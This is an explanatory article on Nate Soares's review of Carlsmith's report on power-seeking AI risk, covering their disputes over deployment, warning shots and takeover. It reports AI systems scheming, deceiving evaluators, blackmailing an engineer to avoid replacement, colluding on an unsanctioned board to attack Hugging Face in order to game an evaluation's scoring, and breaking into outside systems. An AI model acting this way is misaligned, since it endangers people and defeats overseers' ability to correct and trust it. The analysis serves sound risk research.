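# Nate Soares's review of Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI: will someone deploy a misaligned system?

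## What did Carlsmith's report argue, and how far did Soares's odds differ?

Power-seeking AI is AI that tries to gain or keep influence over people and resources in ways its makers did not intend. Since the 2000s, some philosophers and computer scientists have argued that such systems, if capable enough, could permanently take control of the future from humanity. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (April 2021), Joe Carlsmith, a senior research analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, broke this argument into steps and gave each step a probability. He estimated a chance of about 5% that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe is an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be. Extinction would qualify, and Carlsmith thinks a permanent, unintended loss of power to AI systems very likely would too, even if people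 survived.

Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, reviewed the report and put the same chance at 77% or more. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, called Carlsmith's work clear and well reasoned and agreed that the risk is at least 5%, but thought that number far too low. Much of the difference arises because Soares expects developers and governments to handle the danger so badly that somebody deploys a misaligned system before anyone has worked out how to make a safe one.

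### A review by request

Open Philanthropy sent the report to outside readers with a questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, and asked them for objections and rough probabilities. It wanted numbers because, in its experience, even rough ones are more informative than words such as "plausible" or "significant risk." Twelve reviewers, including Soares, eventually let it publish their comments.

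Soares described his contribution as quick and dirty. Carlsmith wrote replies under individual passages, and Soares answered some of them. Rob Bensinger, who also helped Soares with writing for MIRI's blog, condensed several of the answers into what he labeled partial summaries. Because the wording is Bensinger's, these summaries deserve a little less weight than the main text. The edited exchange appeared on the forum LessWrong on 13 November 2021, according to the archive of GreaterWrong (2021), an alternative site for reading the forum.

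### What counts as a misaligned system

Carlsmith confined his argument to what he called APS systems, which have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It plans agentically if it makes and carries out plans to pursue objectives, using a model of the world. It has strategic awareness if that model is accurate enough to predict what it could do if it gained or lost power. For example, a strategically aware system could work out what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, about as well as a person could. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans agentically but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game. An APS system need not match humans at everything,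 so one that excels only at hacking could qualify.

Carlsmith defines misaligned behavior as unintended behavior that stems from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a stock isn't misaligned in this sense, since it was still pursuing the objective its designers intended. Carlsmith compares misalignment to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation. He worries mainly about misaligned power-seeking, which he expects to be common among misaligned APS systems because power helps with almost any objective. Writers on AI call this idea instrumental convergence.

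He then distinguishes two standards of safety. A fully "PS-aligned" system (PS for power-seeking) would never seek power in unintended ways on any physically possible input. A practically PS-aligned system avoids doing so on the inputs it will actually receive. His odds use the practical standard, so a system counts as misaligned if it would seek power in unintended ways on some input it receives once deployed. Whether a system meets the standard depends partly on where people deploy it and what they let it do. The same software could be safe in a locked-down laboratory but misaligned on the open internet.

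A system is deployed when it leaves development and testing and gains influence in the world, even if only through people who follow its advice. For simplicity, Carlsmith treats deployment as a single moment, though he grants that it is often gradual. OpenAI, for example, first gave its language model GPT-3 to a few users, then offered wider access through an interface it controlled. A system breaking out of its test environment also counts, as "unintentional deployment."

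### Six premises and their product

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls Carlsmith's version a leading formulation of the argument, although he finds the usual defenses of it unpersuasive. He also supplies convenient labels for the six premises. With Carlsmith's odds attached, they run as follows:

1. **Possibility (65%).** By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems.
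2. **Incentives (80%).** There are strong incentives to build them.
3. **Alignment difficulty (40%).** It is much harder to build APS systems that would stay practically PS-aligned than to build misaligned ones that are still "superficially attractive to deploy."
4. **Power-seeking (65%).** Some deployed systems seek power in misaligned ways and, between them, do more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. **Disempowerment (40%).** This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
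6. **Catastrophe (95%).** That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith based his estimate for possibility on forecasts by colleagues at Open Philanthropy and on expert opinion. He left a 20% chance that the premise about incentives was false, because collections of narrow, specialized tools might do the valuable work without planning or strategic awareness. He expected full alignment to be very hard, but he could imagine developers meeting the practical standard, for instance by selecting strongly against visible power-seeking during training. He thought $1 trillion of damage, which he equated to about six Hurricane Katrinas, fell far short of defeating the whole human race.

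Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so Carlsmith multiplies them to get about 5% (65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95%). He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes in which one of the premises is false. Using his lowest and highest plausible figures gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and he later raised his own estimate above 10%. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, came close to the original 5% when he filled in his own numbers for the Alignment Newsletter before looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3%, then raised it to about 4%.

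### Soares's numbers

Soares worked mainly from a shorter version of the argument in Carlsmith's appendix, which has three steps. The first is that APS systems become possible by 2070, which Carlsmith put at 65% and Soares at 85%. The second is that aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that are superficially attractive to deploy, which Carlsmith put at 35% and Soares at 95%. The third is that deployed misaligned systems disempower humanity on the scale of an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith put at 20% and Soares at 95%. Multiplying the three gives about 5% for Carlsmith, as before, and 77% for Soares.

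Soares thought even 77% was somewhat low, partly because he suspected that splitting a claim into steps and multiplying their probabilities makes the answer too low. He also saw routes to catastrophe outside the three steps. According to Bensinger's summary, when Carlsmith asked which routes he had in mind, Soares pointed mostly to unintentional deployment, in which a misaligned system gets loose even though nobody found it attractive to deploy.

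As a check, Soares then gave off-the-cuff probabilities for all six premises, rounded to the nearest 5%. They multiply to about 69%. Dividing each one by Carlsmith's probability for the same premise shows where the two disagree.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Soares ÷ Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
| Incentives | 80% | 100% | 1.25 |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 90% | 2.25 |
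| Power-seeking | 65% | 95% | 1.5 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 95% | 2.4 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 1.05 |
| All six | about 5% | about 69% | about 13 |

Alignment difficulty and disempowerment account for most of the gap between Soares's and Carlsmith's estimates. Using Soares's figures for just those two premises in Carlsmith's calculation raises the risk from 5% to 27%, a factor of more than five. The other four premises combined contribute a factor of about two and a half. Using only Soares's figure for possibility raises Carlsmith's 5% to less than 7%.

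Soares and Carlsmith spend a good part of their exchange on timelines, but that disagreement explains little of the gap between 5% and 69%. Soares argued that AI had plausibly come further since 1970 than it still had to go, and that it had already overcome the obstacles people used to name, such as image recognition and Go. Carlsmith answered that some remaining task might prove very hard, as emulating a human brain has despite decades of good neuroscience.

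Carlsmith explained the gap to Soares by saying that he put more weight on comparatively optimistic assumptions about many variables at once, including the ease of alignment, the speed of AI progress and the competence of civilization. He therefore kept a substantial chance of "no" on several premises where Soares was above 90%, and these differences compounded when multiplied together.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who also reviewed the report, had made the same point in the comments under Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He multiplied Carlsmith's odds for alignment difficulty, power-seeking and disempowerment and got about 10%. To him, that looked like 90% confidence that humanity would solve the problem in time if the problem is real. Soares's figures for the same three premises multiply to 81%.

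Soares's and Carlsmith's odds are not strictly comparable, because Soares said he was using his own notion of a worrying AI system in place of Carlsmith's. He meant roughly a system that can think long and deeply enough to invent things like lethal nanotechnology, which is more dangerous than the weakest system that would qualify as APS. Some of the gap on disempowerment may therefore arise because the two men were picturing different systems.

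### Where the willingness to deploy comes in

Of the six premises in Carlsmith's report, the one about alignment difficulty covers whether someone will deploy a misaligned system, but only implicitly, through the words "superficially attractive to deploy." The premise is that building an aligned system is harder than building a misaligned one that people will still want to use. How easy the second task is depends on how much those people demand. If executives and generals insist on strong evidence of safety, a misaligned system has to be very good at deception to be deployed, but if they will accept nearly anything that is useful or that a rival already has, almost any capable misaligned system will meet their standard.

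So the 40% and the 90% each combine a view about technology with a view about human caution. Soares suspected that much of his disagreement with Carlsmith on this premise came from that one phrase, since he expected people to deploy systems that did not even look particularly good. He thought the premise could hold without alignment being extraordinarily hard, as long as alignment took longer than the interval between the first sufficiently capable system and the first reckless deployment. Carlsmith expected testing to expose many problems before deployment, and regulation, liability and fear of personal harm to make doubtful systems less tempting. He also told Kokotajlo that he was less convinced misaligned systems would be attractive to deploy.

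Soares never gave a separate probability for deployment, but his other figures imply a minimum. The power-seeking premise can come true only if a misaligned system has already been deployed, by choice or by escape. He gave that premise 95% if the first three premises hold, so he could not consistently give deployment less than 95% under the same condition. Multiplying this by his odds for the first three premises gives at least 73% by 2070. The same calculation gives a minimum of about 14% for Carlsmith, though his own probability could be a good deal higher, since he thought people might deploy misaligned systems and then contain the damage.

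"Near-certain" describes Soares's view only if we assume that capable AI arrives by 2070. On that assumption, his three-step odds imply a 90% chance of catastrophe, against 7% for Carlsmith. Without it, he left a 23% chance of survival, of which 15 percentage points come from futures in which nobody can build such systems by 2070 and only about 8 from futures in which people can build them and survive. Carlsmith asked how the numbers would change if the technology came after 2070, and according to Bensinger's summary, Soares would then give humanity "much better odds."

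## Why did Soares expect someone to deploy a misaligned system?

Soares gave humanity better odds with more time because his argument depends on a race between making AI safe and deploying it. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argued that once a team builds the first AI capable of overpowering humanity, somebody will deploy an unsafe system if making such a system safe takes too long. He named three ways that time could run out. A rival may deploy its own system, or the first team may deploy out of incompetence or because it has no good options left.

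The first developer to deploy sets D, so the least careful developer matters more than the average one. A team that needs two years to align its system gains little by waiting if a rival deploys after one. Even if the team finishes in time, someone else could deploy an unsafe system the following year. Soares therefore thought a careful team would have to use its AI for a "pivotal action," a step that decisively prevents any other AI from wiping out humanity.

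Soares considered why Carlsmith might expect alignment to be solved before someone deployed a misaligned system. Researchers might solve it before the race to deploy began, but Soares thought the work had gone badly so far. Governments and companies might agree to wait, but he considered civilization incapable of coordinating on that scale. Researchers might hold back because they understood the danger, but he expected the field to stay about as competent on alignment as it was in 2021. Or alignment might be easy enough to finish at the last minute. Soares compared this to a programmer hoping that new code would have no bugs, and pointed out that humans invented condoms even though evolution had selected them strongly for reproduction.

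Carlsmith doubted that the work would start so late. He expected researchers to have years of experience with systems weak enough to control but advanced enough to show the real problem. They would learn from these systems and use them as assistants, so much of the alignment work would be done before anyone could build a system too powerful to control. He also thought developers would try a system in limited settings, see what went wrong and withdraw it if necessary, so he found it misleading to imagine them pressing a "big red deploy button" with their fingers crossed. Any extension of the system's reach could be fatal, but how likely that is depends on what people have learned by then.

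This reply works only to the extent that weak systems resemble dangerous ones. Soares expected a system's abilities to jump as its thinking improved, which would make lessons from weaker systems less useful. According to Bensinger's summary, Soares also thought survival depended less on whether the final phase lasted three months or three years than on how well prepared people were when it began. Carlsmith could accept that and still be more hopeful, because he was describing how people would prepare.

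### Three scenarios and a war novel

Soares expected decision-makers to be under so much pressure that they would deploy a system even if it did not look very safe. In one of his scenarios, an AI draws up plans to kill all humans, and its developers retrain it until the plans stop appearing. Safety researchers warn that the training has only hidden the behavior from shallow tests, but the developers carry on. In another, the worried staff have little standing in the organization. They keep pointing out flaws and meeting resistance, and their colleagues still build a hopelessly misaligned system.

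In his remaining scenario, the system is clearly unsafe, but a government already has a copy of the code, has deployed it in a risky way and will probably do something riskier next week. The team decides that its own deployment would be less dangerous. Better tests would not help, because nobody thinks the system is safe. The team's deployment could add to the risk even if the team is right that the government's is more dangerous.

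Soares predicted that the whole period would be more like the wartime absurdity of *Catch-22* than the dutiful pursuit of a clear mission in *Saving Private Ryan*. He cited the 2016 elections and the world's response to the coronavirus as evidence. Carlsmith agreed that both were instructive, and he found the scenario with the government copy easy to imagine. But he thought that if the head of a leading laboratory literally saw an AI planning to kill everyone, the alarm would lead to much more than another round of training. He was less sure that subtler signs would have this effect. He suggested that he and Soares turn their disagreement into specific predictions.

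Carlsmith also argued that some kinds of incompetence would help. People distrust strange new technologies, and governments sometimes regulate them more than they need to, as he thought they had with nuclear power. He expected long delays between building a system and using it widely, as with electricity and self-driving cars, and he doubted that any military would hand its nuclear weapons to the first advanced AI it acquired. He attributed these delays mainly to bureaucracy, practical obstacles and fear of new technology, and less to concern about extinction. Such delays could hold back most users for years, but they would give much less protection against a developer who was in a hurry and answered to nobody.

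### Carlsmith on competition and the number of developers

Carlsmith's report explains more systematically than Soares's review why someone might deploy a system recklessly. A developer that deploys a possibly misaligned system gets the profit or power, while most of the possible harm falls on other people, including future generations. Carlsmith compares this to carbon emissions, although he notes that a reckless AI developer could also die, and soon. Still, a single deployment may add only a little risk, which a developer may accept for money, national strength or scientific glory, and these small risks accumulate across many deployments.

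Competition makes this worse. Alignment work takes time that could go toward making a system more capable, so a developer who fears losing its lead has a reason to cut safety work short. Its rivals then have a reason to do the same. If they refuse, the most powerful systems may end up with the least cautious developers.

Carlsmith also expects the number of developers to grow once anyone can build APS systems, unless somebody prevents it. Some will be overconfident about their systems, and others will care more about profit or work beyond the reach of regulation and liability. To show how strong the temptation to deploy could be, he imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees cleverer than people. The chimpanzees can design vaccines, win elections and plan wars, so people who declined to use them would lose to competitors who did. They cooperate as long as their keepers get the incentives right.

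None of this makes a race to the bottom inevitable. Carlsmith points out that drug companies also compete to be first, yet regulation, lawsuits and market pressure may have kept their safety standards reasonably high. But when he explains his odds for the power-seeking premise, which assumes that alignment is hard, he expects the less responsible actors to start using APS systems despite the risk, and others to feel pressure to follow or be left behind. He is also pessimistic about international coordination. So he accepts much of the argument from many developers if alignment is hard. He was much less sure than Soares that it would be, and more hopeful that people could contain the damage afterward.

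### An illustration with ten developers

An example with invented numbers, which neither Soares nor Carlsmith used, shows how much depends on that proviso. Suppose ten developers can build a dangerous system, and each has a 20% chance of deploying a misaligned one. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten refrain is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the chance that at least one deploys is about 89%.

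Their decisions would not be independent, because the difficulty of alignment affects every developer, as Carlsmith observes. Suppose instead that alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that each developer has a 1% chance of deploying a misaligned system if it is easy and a 40% chance if it is hard. A single developer's overall chance is still about 20%, but the chance that at least one of the ten deploys such a system falls to about 54%, the average of 10% in the easy case and 99% in the hard one.

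| Developers | Independent, 20% each | Alignment easy, 1% each | Alignment hard, 40% each | Easy or hard equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49% | 3% | 78% | 41% |
| 10 | 89% | 10% | 99% | 54% |
| 20 | 99% | 18% | over 99% | 59% |

When nobody knows whether alignment is easy, going from ten developers to twenty raises the probability of a misaligned deployment by only five percentage points. If alignment is known to be hard, ten developers already make a misaligned deployment nearly certain.

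In *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith's collection of responses, a software engineer on an AI research team, listed as Anonymous 1, thought Carlsmith had too many actors in mind. The engineer objected to the comparison with climate change because far more people can emit carbon than could build an APS system. The objection is reasonable, but cutting the number of actors from ten to three still leaves a 78% chance that someone deploys a misaligned system in the hard case. The objection also counts only actors who could build a system, and the government in Soares's scenario needed only a copy of someone else's.

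Eli Lifland, a forecaster whose review Carlsmith added to the page in 2022, had nearly the opposite complaint. He thought the report's six steps led readers to ask whether a particular system would disempower humanity, when they should ask how likely the world is to reach a state in which no actor will deploy such a system. That state is much harder to achieve, and Lifland suspected that overlooking it made people's estimates of the risk too low. Carlsmith agreed that the report could have stressed the need for such a state, but he did not want to widen the question to everything that a good future requires.

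Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, questioned how hard alignment is. In his answers to Open Philanthropy's questionnaire, he largely accepted Carlsmith's account of deployment and said the chimpanzee analogy had shifted his view slightly. He agreed that as more groups decide independently, it becomes more likely that one of them misjudges the risk or has extreme preferences. But he gave the alignment premise only 15%, against Carlsmith's 40%, because he thought developers might train power-seeking out of a system even if its objectives were wrong in other ways. He suggested that a useful AI that kills everyone might be a very unnatural product to create. If trainers consistently punish anything close to violence or coercion, he argued, the system should come to rate such actions badly whenever it considers them.

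Carlsmith called this possibility one of his main sources of optimism. But he worried that trainers see only behavior, so a system that behaves well in order to gain power later would earn the same rewards as one that doesn't seek power. Training would then reinforce the scheming along with the good behavior. If Garfinkel is right, most developers belong in the table's easy column, and having many of them is much less alarming.

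### The unilateralist's curse

Someone could deploy a misaligned system without being greedy or reckless. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, modeled a group of people who all want the common good. Any one of them can take an action that affects everybody, and each estimates its value with some random error, so whether it happens depends on the most optimistic estimate. If the action is harmful, and each of N people has probability p of mistaking it for a good one, the chance that somebody acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In one of their examples p is about 16%, so with four people the chance is about 50%.

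Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position hold back more than their own judgment suggests, and that they be more cautious the larger the group is. They also describe the reverse problem, in which one member can spoil something that needs everyone's cooperation. An agreement among all developers to wait would also face this problem, since a single refusal could end it.

The model fits AI imperfectly because it treats errors as independent. AI developers use similar methods and read the same research, so they may all be right or wrong together. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* also objects that history does not clearly support the advice of Bostrom and colleagues, as they concede. Some people who acted alone did a lot of good. But this objection matters most when the value of an action is in doubt, and Soares was discussing the deployment of a system that is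 assumed to overpower humanity.

LessWrong readers of the exchange disagreed about what the main dispute was. One commenter thought it was inner alignment, the problem of getting a system to adopt the objective that its training rewards, and had seen no decisive argument that this problem was extremely hard. Another replied that optimism about global coordination and about outer alignment, which means choosing the right objective to reward, mattered much more. Both could be right, since whether people have enough time depends on how hard alignment is and how well they coordinate. The illustration gives some support to the first commenter, though, because its results depend far more on whether alignment is easy than on whether there are ten developers or twenty.

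### How developers behaved in 2025 and 2026

By late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the strongest publicly available models, and Meta and the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba were among those behind them. In an essay of 30 November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He added that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). If those gaps persist, other teams could build a dangerous system within months of the first, which is close to what Soares assumed. However, researchers have been studying misbehavior in weaker systems for years, as Carlsmith predicted.

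Developers have also faced a mild version of Soares's retraining scenario. In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that an outside evaluator, Apollo Research, had advised against releasing an early version because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic trained the model further, judged that it had largely dealt with the problem and released the final version. In a contrived test where that version faced replacement, it often tried to blackmail an engineer. Testing caught the problem before release, as Carlsmith expected, but Anthropic responded with more training and released a system it knew would misbehave in some circumstances. Since Claude Opus 4 was nowhere near able to overpower humanity, the decision is only weak evidence of what a company would do with a system that could.

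Moonshot showed some restraint of another kind by removing cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above the previous model's 33%. Moonshot then published the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone with suitable hardware can use to run it. Once a developer has published a system's weights, it can no longer withdraw the system when something goes wrong, which makes the gradual correction that Carlsmith described much harder.

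Anthropic's own restraint is harder to reconcile with *Catch-22*, because a leading company accepted a real setback before any disaster forced it to. Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, so that it could improve security and alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 staff to safety work, and Amodei asked Congress for rules on AI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. He had already called for a slowdown in September, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

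The delay gives Anthropic at least six weeks to work on safety, but in December 2026 forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities worldwide by a median of two to three days. A cautious company can reduce the chance that it deploys something dangerous, but it cannot stop other companies from doing so.

Soares had by then concluded that nothing short of a general halt would be enough. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that everyone will die if any group anywhere builds superintelligence with methods like today's, and they call for an international ban. The argument with Carlsmith was mostly about deployment, but in the book the danger begins when somebody builds the system. If they are right, a company that waits until release to be careful has waited too long.

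The philosopher William MacAskill, who puts the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at roughly 1% to 10%, thinks promoting this view could do harm. In remarks quoted in *a reply to macaskill on if anyone builds it everyone dies*, he worries that people will neglect easier ways to reduce the risk, or despair because a decades-long ban will never happen. He also fears they will make bad tradeoffs, such as centralizing AI development so heavily that a takeover by humans with bad aims becomes more likely. With fewer developers, there are fewer chances for somebody to be reckless, but those who remain have more power.

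## Would a serious accident make developers and governments stop?

Carlsmith gives humanity a 60% chance of keeping power if misaligned AI does more than $1 trillion of damage, while Soares gives it 5%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares argued that an AI able to do that much damage would usually be able to kill everyone, so large warning shots, meaning harmful failures that people contain and can learn from, would be rare. He also thought society would waste such a warning if it got one.

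### From a trillion dollars of damage to extinction

Soares focused largely on decisive strategic advantage, a lead in capability large enough to overpower the rest of the world. He worried far less about an AI that makes a lot of money on the stock market than about one that could wipe out humanity in an afternoon. He imagined a system designing microscopic machines that spread unnoticed into every person's bloodstream and then kill everyone at once. He thought a system that understood the science well enough would need little else, because living cells already build complicated molecular machinery and anyone with an internet connection can get money and hire people for physical work. Carlsmith's report gives more weight to physical obstacles, since some research requires laboratories, workers and experiments, which take time and are hard to hide.

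Soares expected abilities to jump because getting 90% of the way to understanding such a machine does not give anyone 90% of its effect. He could do things with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he could not do with a million hours by six-year-olds. If developers spend most of their time taking an AI from the level of a rat to that of a monkey, he suggested, they might in a single weekend pass the range that produces survivable disasters.

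Carlsmith answered that technologies tend to improve gradually even when they have an obvious threshold. Microsoft Word got steadily better from version to version. The first airplanes, in 1903, flew only hundreds of feet, and planes took time to reach the 1,600 miles or so needed to cross the Atlantic nonstop. He found the comparison with six-year-olds more convincing, and thought a tenfold increase in a model's size might plausibly improve its thinking a lot.

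According to Bensinger's summary, Soares granted that a mostly finished design would let its owner do "a lot of cool things," but would not be enough to save the world. This weakens his case about warning shots, because some of those things are presumably destructive, and an AI at that stage could cause a disaster without being able to kill everyone.

Carlsmith notes that an AI that understands why power is useful may soon also understand the consequences of getting caught. If so, the period of open power-seeking could be very short, or never come, even if abilities grow slowly. This possibility supports Soares's conclusion better than the nanotechnology example does, because it requires no sudden jump in abilities. A system that could do a trillion dollars of damage but expected people to stop it afterward would have a reason to wait, so survivable disasters would come mainly from systems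 that misjudged their chances.

Carlsmith conceded part of the point. He told Soares he had been thinking about revising his odds of disempowerment, because he might have underestimated how likely AI is to take over completely in a world where it does a trillion dollars of damage.

### Warnings that fail and warnings that work

Soares predicted that business interests would keep research going after an accident, and that people would tell themselves the system had failed only because it was too stupid. Carlsmith shares some of this pessimism. He wrote that people should be very worried if early systems lie, break out of contained environments, get unauthorized access to resources or manipulate their rewards. But he thought it overoptimistic to rely on such warnings, for three reasons:

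- Developers may recognize a problem without solving it. If they penalize a system for lying, it may learn only to avoid lies that they would detect.
- Warnings may become rarer as systems improve, whether or not alignment does, because a more capable system can better predict what its overseers will catch. Developers may then conclude that they have fixed the fault.
- Some developers may carry on even when everyone knows that current methods are inadequate.

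Soares compared this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, yet the problem was still getting worse when he wrote. He acknowledged that harm from AI might be more immediate and easier to trace to its cause, which should make people quicker to act.

The report also gives examples of restraint. High-profile accidents contributed to a large reduction in the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States. Nuclear weapons had spread less by 2021 than Carlsmith thinks he would have expected in 1950. People have refrained from cloning humans, mainly for ethical reasons. When Soares wrote that civilization squanders every warning, Carlsmith pointed to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were much smaller disasters than Covid-19.

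Nuclear power is an imperfect precedent because it had substitutes, and a country that stopped building reactors did not become weaker than its military rivals. Nuclear weapons are a closer precedent for what Soares feared. Restraint mostly limited how many countries had them, while the leading powers kept their arsenals. A similar outcome for AI would reduce the number of developers without ending the race among the leading ones.

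Carlsmith also described a disaster that he thought would change everything: a rogue AI crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people with biological weapons, and survivors stop it only by turning off the internet and destroying huge numbers of computers. He could readily imagine that research bans would follow, and that nations would threaten to bomb anyone who built a large enough computing cluster. According to Bensinger's summary, Soares agreed that such a disaster might have that effect but did not expect one to happen. The AI would have to be capable enough to kill 50 million people but not capable enough to kill everyone, and he thought that range of capability was too narrow for an AI to land in.

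Soares's position is therefore hard to refute with a historical example, because he can say that any small accident will change little and that humanity probably won't survive one large enough to matter. But people can check in time whether he is right that small accidents will not lead to serious restraint.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another reviewer, thought people could correct misaligned systems fairly easily unless AI advanced very suddenly or many systems deceived people in similar ways for years. In his answers to Open Philanthropy, he argued that a rogue system would face many other advanced AIs, including specialized cyber defense programs, and that this competition would keep it in check, as competition does China and Amazon. Governments could also intercept shipments of computing hardware or fire missiles at data centers. He pictured a frightening incident followed by a moratorium,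 during which researchers would use narrower systems to work on alignment. He put the chance of disempowerment at 20%, half Carlsmith's figure.

Carlsmith replied that if nobody knows how to align advanced systems, the competing ones will all be misaligned. Their rivalry would protect people only if people could still compete with them, and conflicts among humans have done little to protect chimpanzees. His argument about the moratorium was much like Soares's. Systems frightening enough to make the whole world halt a profitable industry, but too weak to defeat humanity, might occupy only "a narrow band" of capability.

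Aschenbrenner also thought society was far too cautious about new technology, and he too cited the pandemic. Authorities had suspended Johnson & Johnson's Covid vaccine over extremely rare side effects, and no country had tried to speed up vaccine development in 2020 by deliberately infecting volunteers. Soares saw recklessness in the same pandemic because he looked at research on dangerous viruses. Both can be right, because a company needs a regulator's permission to sell a vaccine, whereas much research can go ahead unless somebody forbids it. Whether society is too cautious or too reckless about AI may depend a good deal on whether developers need permission to deploy it.

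### The Covid bet

Soares called Covid-19 a $10 trillion warning shot about pandemics. He invited readers to bet on whether the world would respond by conclusively stopping gain-of-function research, which alters viruses and other agents in ways that can make them more dangerous, and whether anyone would build and maintain systems for developing and deploying vaccines quickly. His own answer was "Not even close." He asked why a civilization that could not ban research with dubious benefits and only a handful of academics behind it would restrain AI, which has visible benefits and enormous business interests behind it. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling.

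The United States has since done more about gain-of-function research than Soares's answer suggests. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research at home or abroad. The director of the National Institutes of Health called this the first explicit prohibition, in NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The government acted despite objections from some of the scientists involved. The American Society for Microbiology said the policy would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

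But this is far from a worldwide ban. The U.S. Government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop all such research by American organizations, and it has left a group of officials to consider privately funded work. It can only encourage other countries to follow. Federal agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance, although an earlier suspension of funding stays in force until they do.

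The American record on vaccines supports Soares. In August 2025 the US health department (HHS, 2025) announced that it was winding down work on mRNA vaccines, the type that companies had developed quickly against Covid-19. It canceled 22 projects worth nearly $500 million and said it would start no new ones (ABC News, *RFK Jr. cancels at least $500M in mRNA vaccine funding*, 2025). Others are still working on vaccine readiness. *Realising the 100 Days Mission* (Brown University Pandemic Center, 2026) presents a joint report on how defense and health agencies could help meet an international goal of having vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat.

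Governments have also been slow to cooperate internationally. The WHO's member states adopted a legally binding pandemic agreement on 20 May 2025, but it is not yet in force. According to the WHO, countries cannot ratify it until they adopt an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and treatments developed from them, and 60 countries must then ratify it. Cullinan's *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (2026) reported that negotiators still had no consensus on the annex at the start of November 2026. Algeria, speaking for a group of African countries, insisted that access to pathogens and a share of the benefits must go together. Later that month, the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the target for the annex.

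Soares is winning the bet on the terms he set. "Not even close" is too harsh a description of the American funding ban, but that ban came more than six years after the pandemic began. An AI ban that came that late would do little good if competitors are only months apart. The comparison may be a little unfair to governments, because people still dispute whether research had anything to do with the origin of Covid-19. If an AI system attacked people and investigators could show who had built it, the case for a ban would be much clearer.

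### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, published its findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

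Between late July and early September, Anthropic also disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

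Carlsmith's list of warning signs includes breaking out of containment and getting unauthorized access, and OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot." But the damage was far below $1 trillion, so these incidents are weak evidence about how many systems could do that much damage without being able to kill everyone. Soares never denied that weaker systems would misbehave. The incidents are better evidence about how people respond to a warning.

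On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training, Axios reported that month. The company paused work again from 20 September to 1 October, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out the company's new rules. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, can halt a model's output within 35 seconds, and requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and then to release. It also requires safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough.

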